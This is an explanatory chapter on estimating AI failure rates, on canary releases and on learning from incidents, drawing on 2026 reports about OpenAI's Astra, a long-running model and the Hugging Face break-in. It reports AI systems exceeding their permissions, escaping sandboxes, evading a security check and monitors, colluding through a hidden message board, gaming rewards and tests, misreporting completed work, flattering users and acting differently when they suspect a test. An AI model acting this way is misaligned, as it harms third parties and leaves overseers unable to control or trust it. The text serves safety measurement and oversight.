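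### When nothing is flagged

Suppose a detector has watched a million events without flagging any. The chance that a given event is a failure and the detector flags it is *sb*, so the chance of getting through *n* events with no true alarm is (1 − *sb*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *sb* is about 3/*n*, because *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 95% confidence,

*b* < 3 / (*sn*).

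If a detector with 50% sensitivity flags none of a million events, the base rate of failures is below 6 per million. If the sensitivity is unknown, the lack of flags doesn't set an upper limit on that rate, because a detector that doesn't work would also flag nothing.

A detector that flags nothing is often broken. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it should flag about 5,000 of a million harmless events, so if it flags none, it has almost certainly stopped working. Engineers can test it by planting failures. If it flags all 20 planted failures, they can be 95% confident that it catches more than 86% of real ones, provided the planted failures are as easy to spot as real ones.

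The rule also assumes that the events are independent and resemble the ones the operator cares about. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. If Apollo's check catches every false label, the rate with the explanation is below 0.015%, less than a tenth of the ordinary rate. But 20,000 runs of one task give almost no information about how often Astra would falsify data in another.

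### Rates in tests and in use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) separates fixed tests for known risks from monitoring during training and deployment. A test can compare models, but it seldom gives a base rate, because its designers decide how strongly to tempt the model. The Astra system card contains these results, among others:

| What the model did | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
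| Earned a flag for serious misbehavior on a replayed internal coding task | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Falsified data labels in Apollo's ordinary runs | 0.17% | 36% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with a policy on when to ask for approval | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Did so without that policy | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 19% | 64% |

Astra did better than Sol in every row, but its rate varied about three-hundredfold across rows. Only the first row comes close to measuring ordinary use. OpenAI deliberately filled the office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and the barriers in the last row were mostly low-stakes.

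A small change in instructions can also change the failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In a separate test of its own, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut attacks on out-of-bounds systems to less than 1% of the level under its simpler research setup. A company therefore needs to measure failures in the setting where it plans to use the defense.

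### Finding failures to count

A company has to know that a kind of failure exists before it can count it. Sheahan describes a method for finding unknown kinds. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, then assess whether the model caused it. In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake was discovered only because the user complained.

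Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Searching these conversations helps find examples, but they are a poor sample for estimating how often violations happen. If moods worsened in 10% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about a fifth of all violations. Most of the others would occur where the user seemed content, perhaps because the user believed a false answer.

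Sheahan tested the judges on conversations with a higher rate of bad behavior than ordinary traffic. The judges' F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, would therefore not apply to ordinary traffic.

More capable judges did better in this test, with GPT-5 ahead of two older OpenAI models, o3 and o1. So a company that upgrades its judge may see more flags even if its product has not changed. To measure a trend, it should run the new judge on its old conversations as well.

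After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs in millions of past training and evaluation runs, using detection methods it had improved since the incident. Because OpenAI had kept the records, it could measure failures that nobody had been looking for when they happened.

The review found that cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the models in the incident. In one of those runs, the model also probed out-of-bounds parts of its environment more often as training went on. For example, one agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no way to do that. The agent explored the computer, discovered that its browser had full administrative rights, and used them to change the time, which earned it a reward.

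Unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant in that training run, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A single overall rate would have hidden this. If agents leave 1,000 harmless notes a week and the number of serious messages rises from 1 to 20, the total goes up by only 2%.

These trends are more reliable than the rates. If a detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same throughout training, its errors affect early and late measurements alike, so a rise in flags reflects a rise in failures. If the models had been learning to hide their behavior, the true rise would have been steeper than the measured one. The models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders, which is some evidence that they had not been learning to hide it. It is less clear what should count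 as cheating. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project, and OpenAI points out that users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut.

### Replaying real coding tasks

The simulation in the first row of the table came closer to measuring how often failures happen in ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its internal coding records, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor then judged each model's chain of thought and graded the turn's severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data from cloud storage without approval.

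Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Allowing for chance, Astra's flag rate is probably between 30% and 70% lower than Sol's. Flags at levels 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, although Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

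Whether Astra also misbehaved half as often depends on the monitor's errors. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless turns, about 27 of each model's flags are false. That leaves 7 real failures for Astra and 46 for Sol, a much larger improvement than in the raw counts. If the monitor instead raises no false alarms but catches 80% of Sol's serious failures and only 40% of Astra's, the corrected rates are 0.17% for Sol and 0.16% for Astra, so the improvement almost disappears.

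The monitor could plausibly be less sensitive to Astra's failures than to Sol's, because it relied on the chain of thought and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. To cancel the improvement, the monitor would have to be less than half as sensitive to Astra's failures as to Sol's. OpenAI could settle the question by measuring the monitor's sensitivity on each model.

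The replays were fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick out the original turn chose Astra's replay instead 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But each replay covered only one turn, so the simulation could miss failures that build up over a long session. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI itself argued that evaluations are most useful when they match the kinds and lengths of tasks in real deployment.

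*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an outside study, found much higher rates. The study examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works. About 2% of the sessions contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe overselling of success. In one case, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

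Each of these rates is about 30 times Astra's rate of level 3 flags, but Zhang counted whole sessions and OpenAI counted single turns. OpenAI also treats overstated success as mostly low in severity, so some of the overselling that Zhang calls severe might be level 1 or 2 on OpenAI's scale. Until companies and outside researchers agree on a scale, differences between their published rates will partly reflect different definitions.

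### When the failure is an intention

To estimate a rate, someone has to decide which flags are right. This is fairly easy for some failures, such as unapproved deletions, because the user either approved the deletion or didn't. It is much harder to decide whether a model misbehaved on purpose. In one of the replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Astra might have taken the request as permission or recognized that it had none, and its actions could have been the same either way.

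A *misalignment classifier* is a language model that reads an agent's record and judges whether the agent knowingly broke its rules. The main objection to using one to estimate how often this happens is that no ground truth exists to check its judgments against. Testers can check a monitor meant to catch file theft by instructing an agent to steal a file undetected, because the simulation shows whether the file left the system and whether the monitor caught it. When they try to fool a misalignment classifier, they can see whether it flagged the record, but they can't verify whether the agent knowingly broke its rules.

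Suppose an agent writes code with a security hole, and its reasoning includes a plan to escape through the hole later, which makes the intention clear. To fool the classifier, testers would start by removing the plan from the reasoning. The classifier might then miss the case, but a person reading the same record couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary mistake either. Cases become more ambiguous as testers try harder to fool the classifier, so the testers can't produce a convincing figure for its sensitivity.

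Made-up examples cause a different problem, because a classifier tested on them will seem more sensitive than it is. Researchers can create these examples by secretly instructing a model to misbehave, then deleting the instruction from the record so that the model seems to have acted on its own. But models often discuss such instructions openly as they work, which makes the examples too easy to spot.

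Checking a sample of the unflagged records can miss rare failures unless the sample is large. If one in 10,000 unflagged records contains intentional misbehavior, a team that reads 3,000 unflagged records has a 74% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, it would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A misalignment classifier can establish a minimum rate of misbehavior. Suppose a company sets it to flag one record in 1,000 because that is as many as its staff can read. The company chose that rate, so it doesn't show how often the model misbehaves. But if reviewers find clear intentional misbehavior in a fifth of the flagged records, at least 0.02% of all records contain it, and more do if the classifier missed any.

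That minimum is a good reason to use such a classifier despite the objection. It comes from real use, and the examples behind it can help researchers design more realistic tests. Running the classifier also gives a company practice in handling sensitive records and funding large-scale monitoring, which it will need to do when it builds monitors to prevent specific harms. However, people may mistake the minimum for an estimate of the true rate. If the classifier catches only a tenth of cases, the true rate is ten times higher. Later models may also misbehave for different reasons, so a low minimum today is weak evidence about how often they will misbehave.

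Level 4 on OpenAI's scale depends on intention because it covers behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged no level 4 behavior in 54,218 turns. If it caught every case, the rule of three would put the rate below 55 per million. But apart from false alarms, only artificial test cases have triggered level 4. Nobody knows how sensitive the monitor is to real cases, so the absence of flags doesn't set a firm upper limit on the rate.

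### Rates under observation

If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being watched, its measured failure rate applies only to situations in which it has that suspicion. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags. But this excludes only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion. Astra writes down less of its thinking than earlier models did, so its true rate of suspicion may be higher, as the AI news site Transformer noted.

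Suspicion was far more common in Apollo's tests, where Astra expressed it in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it measured were not substantial evidence that Astra was or wasn't aligned.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make a measured failure rate too high as well as too low. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 60 attacks in 499 runs overstate how often it would attack real ones. The institute is running further experiments to find out.

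A company that always monitors its models can use the failure rate under monitoring to decide whether it needs another defense. The same rate would be a poor guide to whether it could safely turn the monitor off. In one of the deterrence experiments described earlier, a model cheated far more often when told that the monitor was down. A company that had measured cheating only with the monitor active might have concluded that it was too rare to be worth monitoring, even though the monitor was keeping it rare. To estimate the rate without monitoring safely, the company could tell the model that the monitor is down but secretly keep the monitor running, which works only if the model believes the message.

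## Releasing to a few users first

Tests are a poor guide to how often a product will fail in ordinary use, so a company may only learn the real rate by letting people use it. A canary release limits the harm from failures by giving the new version to a small share of users first. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of dangerous gases, which overcame the birds first.

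### How a canary release works

A canary release begins after the new version has passed its ordinary tests. As Google's *Canarying Releases* describes it, engineers send a small portion of real traffic to the new version (the canary) and leave the rest on the old one (the control). They choose a few measures of what users notice, such as how many requests fail and how long a response takes, and decide how much worse the canary may be than the control. If the canary stays within that limit, they widen the release. Otherwise they pause the release, restore the old version or ask someone to investigate.

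Google recommends widening a release in stages. In the first stage, which is very small, engineers rely on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes. Later stages include more users, which gives engineers enough data for subtler measures.

The new and old versions should run at the same time, because traffic changes from hour to hour. If engineers replaced the whole system on Monday and compared it with the weekend, they could mistake a change in users' habits for a fault. They also need separate figures for each version. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate is then about 1%, which engineers might dismiss as ordinary noise.

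As with the shop's payment software described earlier, a canary release detects failures among the first users but doesn't prevent them, and it protects everyone else only if a person or program acts on the result. Google used separate programs to detect failures and to act on them. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes CAS, which evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day and never altered the systems it checked. CAS returned a pass or a fail, and a separate tool continued the release, reversed it or alerted a person.

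### How many requests it takes

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 0.1% fail, and a new version doubles that to 0.2%. If the canary and the control are the same size, each needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

requests, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). For a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, *n* is about 23,500.

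A canary with 1% of the traffic receives 10,000 requests a day, so it reaches that number in a little over two days. By then the new version has caused about 24 extra failures. After a full release, it would cause 1,000 extra failures a day until someone restored the old version.

The same formula gives these figures for larger and smaller faults:

| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests needed in each group | Time with a 1% canary | Extra failures by then |
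|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,060 | 2.5 hours | 10 |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 2.4 days | 24 |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 8 days | 39 |
| 0.11% | 1,650,000 | 165 days | 165 |

Few companies would wait 165 days, so a canary release will usually miss small increases in the failure rate. Engineers can shorten the wait by using all the remaining traffic as the control. They then know the old version's failure rate almost exactly, so the canary needs only about 10,000 requests, or one day, to reveal a doubling.

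A canary reduces the number of failures that occur while people work out what is wrong and reverse it. It does not find faults sooner, because a full release would collect 23,500 requests in 34 minutes. But a full release leaves no control group, so engineers might argue for hours about whether the new version is to blame. Each hour would cause about 42 extra failures, compared with fewer than one in the canary.

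This advantage nearly disappears for very rare failures. By the rule of three, a service needs about three million requests for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. At a million requests a day, that takes 300 days with a 1% canary and three days with a full release. In either case, an average of three failures will have occurred by then, so the canary mostly postpones them.

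Watching more measures can reveal more kinds of fault, but it also causes more false alarms. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen. If each of 12 independent measures had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good release would have a 46% chance of setting off at least one. CAS failed a release if any check failed, so it had to learn which checks each service often failed and ignore those. An engineer who kept retrying a dangerous release could therefore train CAS to accept it. Some engineers also distrusted CAS, disregarded its result and released a broken version.

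Davidovič and Beyer estimate that CAS probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. Groups at Google that did not use it had noticeably more serious outages, though those groups may have differed in other ways. The CAS team considered letting some failed releases through to measure the benefit, but outages vary so much in size that it did not expect a clear answer. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. If so, canary releases are worth having, but most incidents still need another defense.

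### OpenAI's long-running model

A trial of an AI model can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model and monitored what it did.

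Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. During one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark called for publishing them online. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them. Another time, a security check blocked the model, and it disguised its actions so that the check would not recognize them. It explained this openly to the user and in its reasoning.

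OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior. Tests built for short tasks give a model few chances to keep trying, and checks on single actions can pass every step of a plan that is unacceptable as a whole.

OpenAI could recognize the problem without a control group of 23,500 requests, because a single clear record is enough to show that the new version can do something the old one never does. For a failure that occurs in one session in 1,000, about 3,000 sessions give a 95% chance of at least one such record. Someone still has to notice it, so the monitoring was as important as the small number of users.

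The company paused access and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the failures it had seen into tests, and found that better results on them led to safer behavior in actual use. It trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had been losing track of them during long tasks. It also let users see more of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. The user can then let the model continue if the alarm was false.

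OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, and the harm was low partly because the command happened to time out.

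The replay is modest evidence. OpenAI published no counts, and the model did not always attempt the same misaligned action again, because its behavior is partly random and the reconstructions were imperfect. Like any test on recorded incidents, the replay left out failures nobody had noticed. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Without the number of sessions, readers cannot use that result to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

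Zvi Mowshowitz praises the pause in his newsletter, thezvi, but objects that OpenAI mostly treated the symptoms. Repeated small releases reduce risk if developers trace each failure to its cause. If they only patch the latest failure, the model may still tend to get around its restrictions, and a more capable successor will find ways that the patches don't cover. Mowshowitz doubts that forgotten instructions were the main problem. The security check supports that doubt, since the model described how it was evading the check as it did so. He also points out that OpenAI could easily notice an escape that ended in a public post, but a model that escaped for another reason might leave nothing so visible.

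OpenAI found that its new tests led to safer behavior, which is some evidence against this objection but does not show that the model had lost the tendency. The trial meant OpenAI could look for a cause while few people were using the model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal use as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring, before any external release.

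### The GPT-4o update

A trial can also mislead a company into a full release. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

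Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users. It tracked how often they gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used the product. These results looked good, and so did most of its tests of the model's behavior. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their doubts. It released the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

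The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

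A larger trial would not have helped if it had used the same measures. People often like agreement, so a sycophantic model can score well with them, and more users would have made OpenAI surer of the wrong conclusion. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so the trial judged the model partly by a measure it had been trained to raise. A similar problem arises when a developer uses a test as a penalty in training and then uses the same test to decide whether to accept the model.

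The length of the trial may have mattered too. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may enjoy a flattering answer during the trial but regret a decision based on it after the trial has ended.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to letting expert judgment block a release, even when the trial figures look good. That should catch more failures of this kind but also cause some false alarms, since testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change in tone. A slower rollout might have helped as well. The update reached everyone in one day, but OpenAI needed about two days of wide use to recognize the problem.

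### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A company can also limit what people use a new model for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. He also announces a voluntary first step, which he calls an experiment. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times notes in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that this pause is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

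The wait resembles a canary release because Anthropic can use the model for other work first and watch for problems. It also blocks a use whose failures could be unusually hard to reverse. If a misaligned model helped design its successor, restoring the old version would not remove its contributions to the new one.

How much Anthropic could learn in 14 days depends on how heavily it uses and monitors the model. At the example's 10,000 requests a day, it would have a 95% chance of seeing any failure more common than about one in 47,000 requests. Waiting 60 to 90 days would lower that threshold to about one in 200,000 to 300,000. But a model that behaves well when it answers questions or fixes bugs might behave differently when it helps to train another model, and the wait postpones that work. Unlike a canary release, which ends with a decision based on results, a waiting period ends on a set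 date unless the company sets conditions for extending it.

Critics have mostly judged the wait by how much it would slow AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland wants longer waits but considers this one useful practice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the wait hopelessly inadequate, because even six generations of models, each with a 14-day wait, would add only 84 days before a possible catastrophe. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop instead. The wait is easier to defend as a way to detect failures, because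 two weeks of close monitoring could reveal common problems before the model influences its successor.

### What a small trial can miss

Some failures develop too slowly for a trial to catch. A two-week canary will miss a fault that appears only after a month of use, even if it includes half of all users. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of the work being tested takes. An AI agent that spends a week on a task therefore needs a trial of more than a week, and a chatbot that might make people emotionally dependent may need one of several months. A company that can't wait that long could keep a small group on the old version after releasing the new one to everyone else. That group would serve as a control when slow effects appeared, although most users would already have been exposed to them.

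A small trial may not limit the harm from an irreversible failure at all. Google's calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the traffic the canary receives, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks, where one request can expose a whole database. OpenAI's long-running model had few users, but it published its results without permission, and outsiders saw them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already adopted the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The effects of an internal test also reached outsiders in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident that summer. The number of people using an agent is therefore a poor measure of how many people it can affect. During a trial, engineers should still block the few actions that nobody could undo.

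A model might also behave differently because it is in a trial. A canary release gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested than an artificial test does, because the requests come from real users. An internal trial loses some of this advantage if the model can tell that its users work for the company that made it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes, and that some may be misaligned only in particular contexts. If those contexts don't arise among the first users, the trial won't reveal the misalignment.

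A model may behave differently when few copies of it are running, even if it can't recognize a trial. Suppose each agent can see the work of six others, as in Vaid's networks, and a company gives a new version to a random 1% of agents. Only about 6% of the new agents would see another new agent. A bad habit that spreads between copies of the new version would hardly show in the trial, but after a full release each agent would have six neighbors to copy it from. The company could test for this by giving the new version to a few whole teams instead of scattered agents.

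### Who takes the risk

The first users, often without knowing it, take on risk to protect everyone else. If a company chooses them at random each time, it can argue that everyone gains. Suppose it releases a new version every week, one in 20 is faulty, and a canary release to 1% of users catches every fault. A user would then get a faulty version about once in 38 years, compared with once every 20 weeks if the company released every version to everyone at once. If the same 1% always went first, those users would still get one every 20 weeks, and only other people would benefit.

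The argument works for a failed page load, which delays each user by a few seconds. It is much weaker when a failure could badly hurt someone, because a lower average risk does not compensate the person who is hurt. A user seeking advice during a mental health crisis would probably not agree to test whether a chatbot had become more sycophantic.

Asking for volunteers solves part of the problem. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would in some cases add an opt-in "alpha" phase before a release. But people who volunteer to test software are probably more skeptical and experienced than the average user, so they may miss the failures that harm vulnerable people most. Employees know the product well, which makes them convenient first users but also unrepresentative ones. Neither group can consent for outsiders, such as the other participants in the benchmark where OpenAI's model published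 its results. A company could start with volunteers, move to a random sample only when the remaining failures are likely to be minor and reversible, and tell the people in it how to return to the old version.

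## Learning from incidents and near misses

The first users of a new release take a risk on everyone else's behalf, and the others benefit only if the company learns from what goes wrong. To learn from an event, the company has to record it, find out why it happened, and get the finding to people who can act on it, and those people have to change something. A detector helps mainly with recording the event.

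If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that a failure leads to a change is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If only one finding in ten reaches someone who can act on it, the chance drops to 5%, and recording every failure would raise it only to 6%.

Engineers can learn from *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, without anyone having to be harmed first. Near misses are also easy to ignore, because no victim demands an explanation. Aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for reporting them, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes drawing on those systems to investigate failures of AI agents.

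### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its other pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning on to TWA.

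The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA still runs the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA pays for it.

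Anyone involved in a flight can file a report with NASA, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA sends back the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and removes other identifying details. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it normally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the person filed a report within ten days, and the FAA has not found them in violation in the past five years.

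At least two analysts read each report sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). They can call the reporter with questions before they remove the reporter's name, and they alert the airport, manufacturer or anyone else who might be able to fix an urgent hazard. NASA cannot order anyone to change anything, so ASRS is detection-only. It also publishes reports in a searchable database and describes some of them in a monthly newsletter, so a pilot at one airline can learn from a near miss at another.

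ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976, and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. These counts do not show how common a problem is, as ASRS warns users. Reporting is voluntary, airline pilots file far more reports than other groups, and a news story about a hazard can prompt more reports even if the hazard has not become more common. The waiver adds another bias, because a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more to gain from reporting it. The number of reports is only a minimum for how often a problem occurred, as is the number of clear cases that a misalignment classifier finds.

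Nobody can say how many crashes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. But its design shows how to get people to report mistakes that no instrument would have caught.

AI companies have weaker reasons to report than pilots do. Pilots may die if nobody fixes a hazard, while a company that admits a failure may lose customers to a competitor, and waiving a fine would not make up for that loss. The position of a company's employees is closer to that of pilots. California's AI safety law protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they raise the alarm, according to CalMatters (2025).

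### How OpenAI missed its warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

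The following timeline draws on OpenAI's August technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 compromise did not know about the board |
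| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 5 | After a shared software service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them and stopped the intrusion | Nothing, because OpenAI had not noticed |
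| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in and detected all of them. In May, the learning process stopped at the third step because the observation did not reach the people who later needed it. On June 27, the responders knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using a message board, but they let the test continue. This may be because an alert about hacking can look like a sign that a hacking test is working.

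The response on July 5 was much stronger. The security team closed the routes the agents had used and reported a flaw to the software's maker, but did not address why agents kept looking for a way out. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, the day after evaluations resumed.

On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the start of the shutdown. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

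OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face, the victim, had stopped it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. A less capable victim might not have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI would then have had nothing to connect with its own alert.

### Would the new monitoring have helped?

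OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It now claims the monitoring in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible because the agents were open about their plans in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorized, then carried on. However, OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behavior, so the result may overstate how well the monitor would recognize the next incident. OpenAI could test this by running the monitor on cases of misbehavior by another company's models that it had not used to improve the monitor.

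Paging staff would also have achieved little if they had responded as they did on June 27. OpenAI's new rules address this. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have the 30 minutes described earlier to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. The June 27 alert was real and the responders had traced its source, so if OpenAI had classed it as that severe, the rules would have called for a pause two weeks before the break-in. On July 19, they would have called for a pause by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

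OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages do not respond, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. The monitor and these automatic stops would together form a partial defense. In the meantime, clearer rules will specify which behavior staff must escalate, which teams have to respond and who can stop or restart a test. These rules should help a warning like the one in May reach the people who need it.

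OpenAI also examined why the agents had started searching for a way out. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In response, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking about it or stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources, because some agents in the incident had dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers believe that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, the training changes matter more than the network repairs.

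A lesson can also fail to spread within a company. By July, OpenAI had added safeguards to the long-running model that escaped during an internal trial. In its first public account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left those safeguards off for ExploitGym because they would have interfered with measuring the models' hacking ability. The agents in the test had more incentive to break out, and more skill at it, than the agents the safeguards guarded against.

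### What outside reviewers found

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

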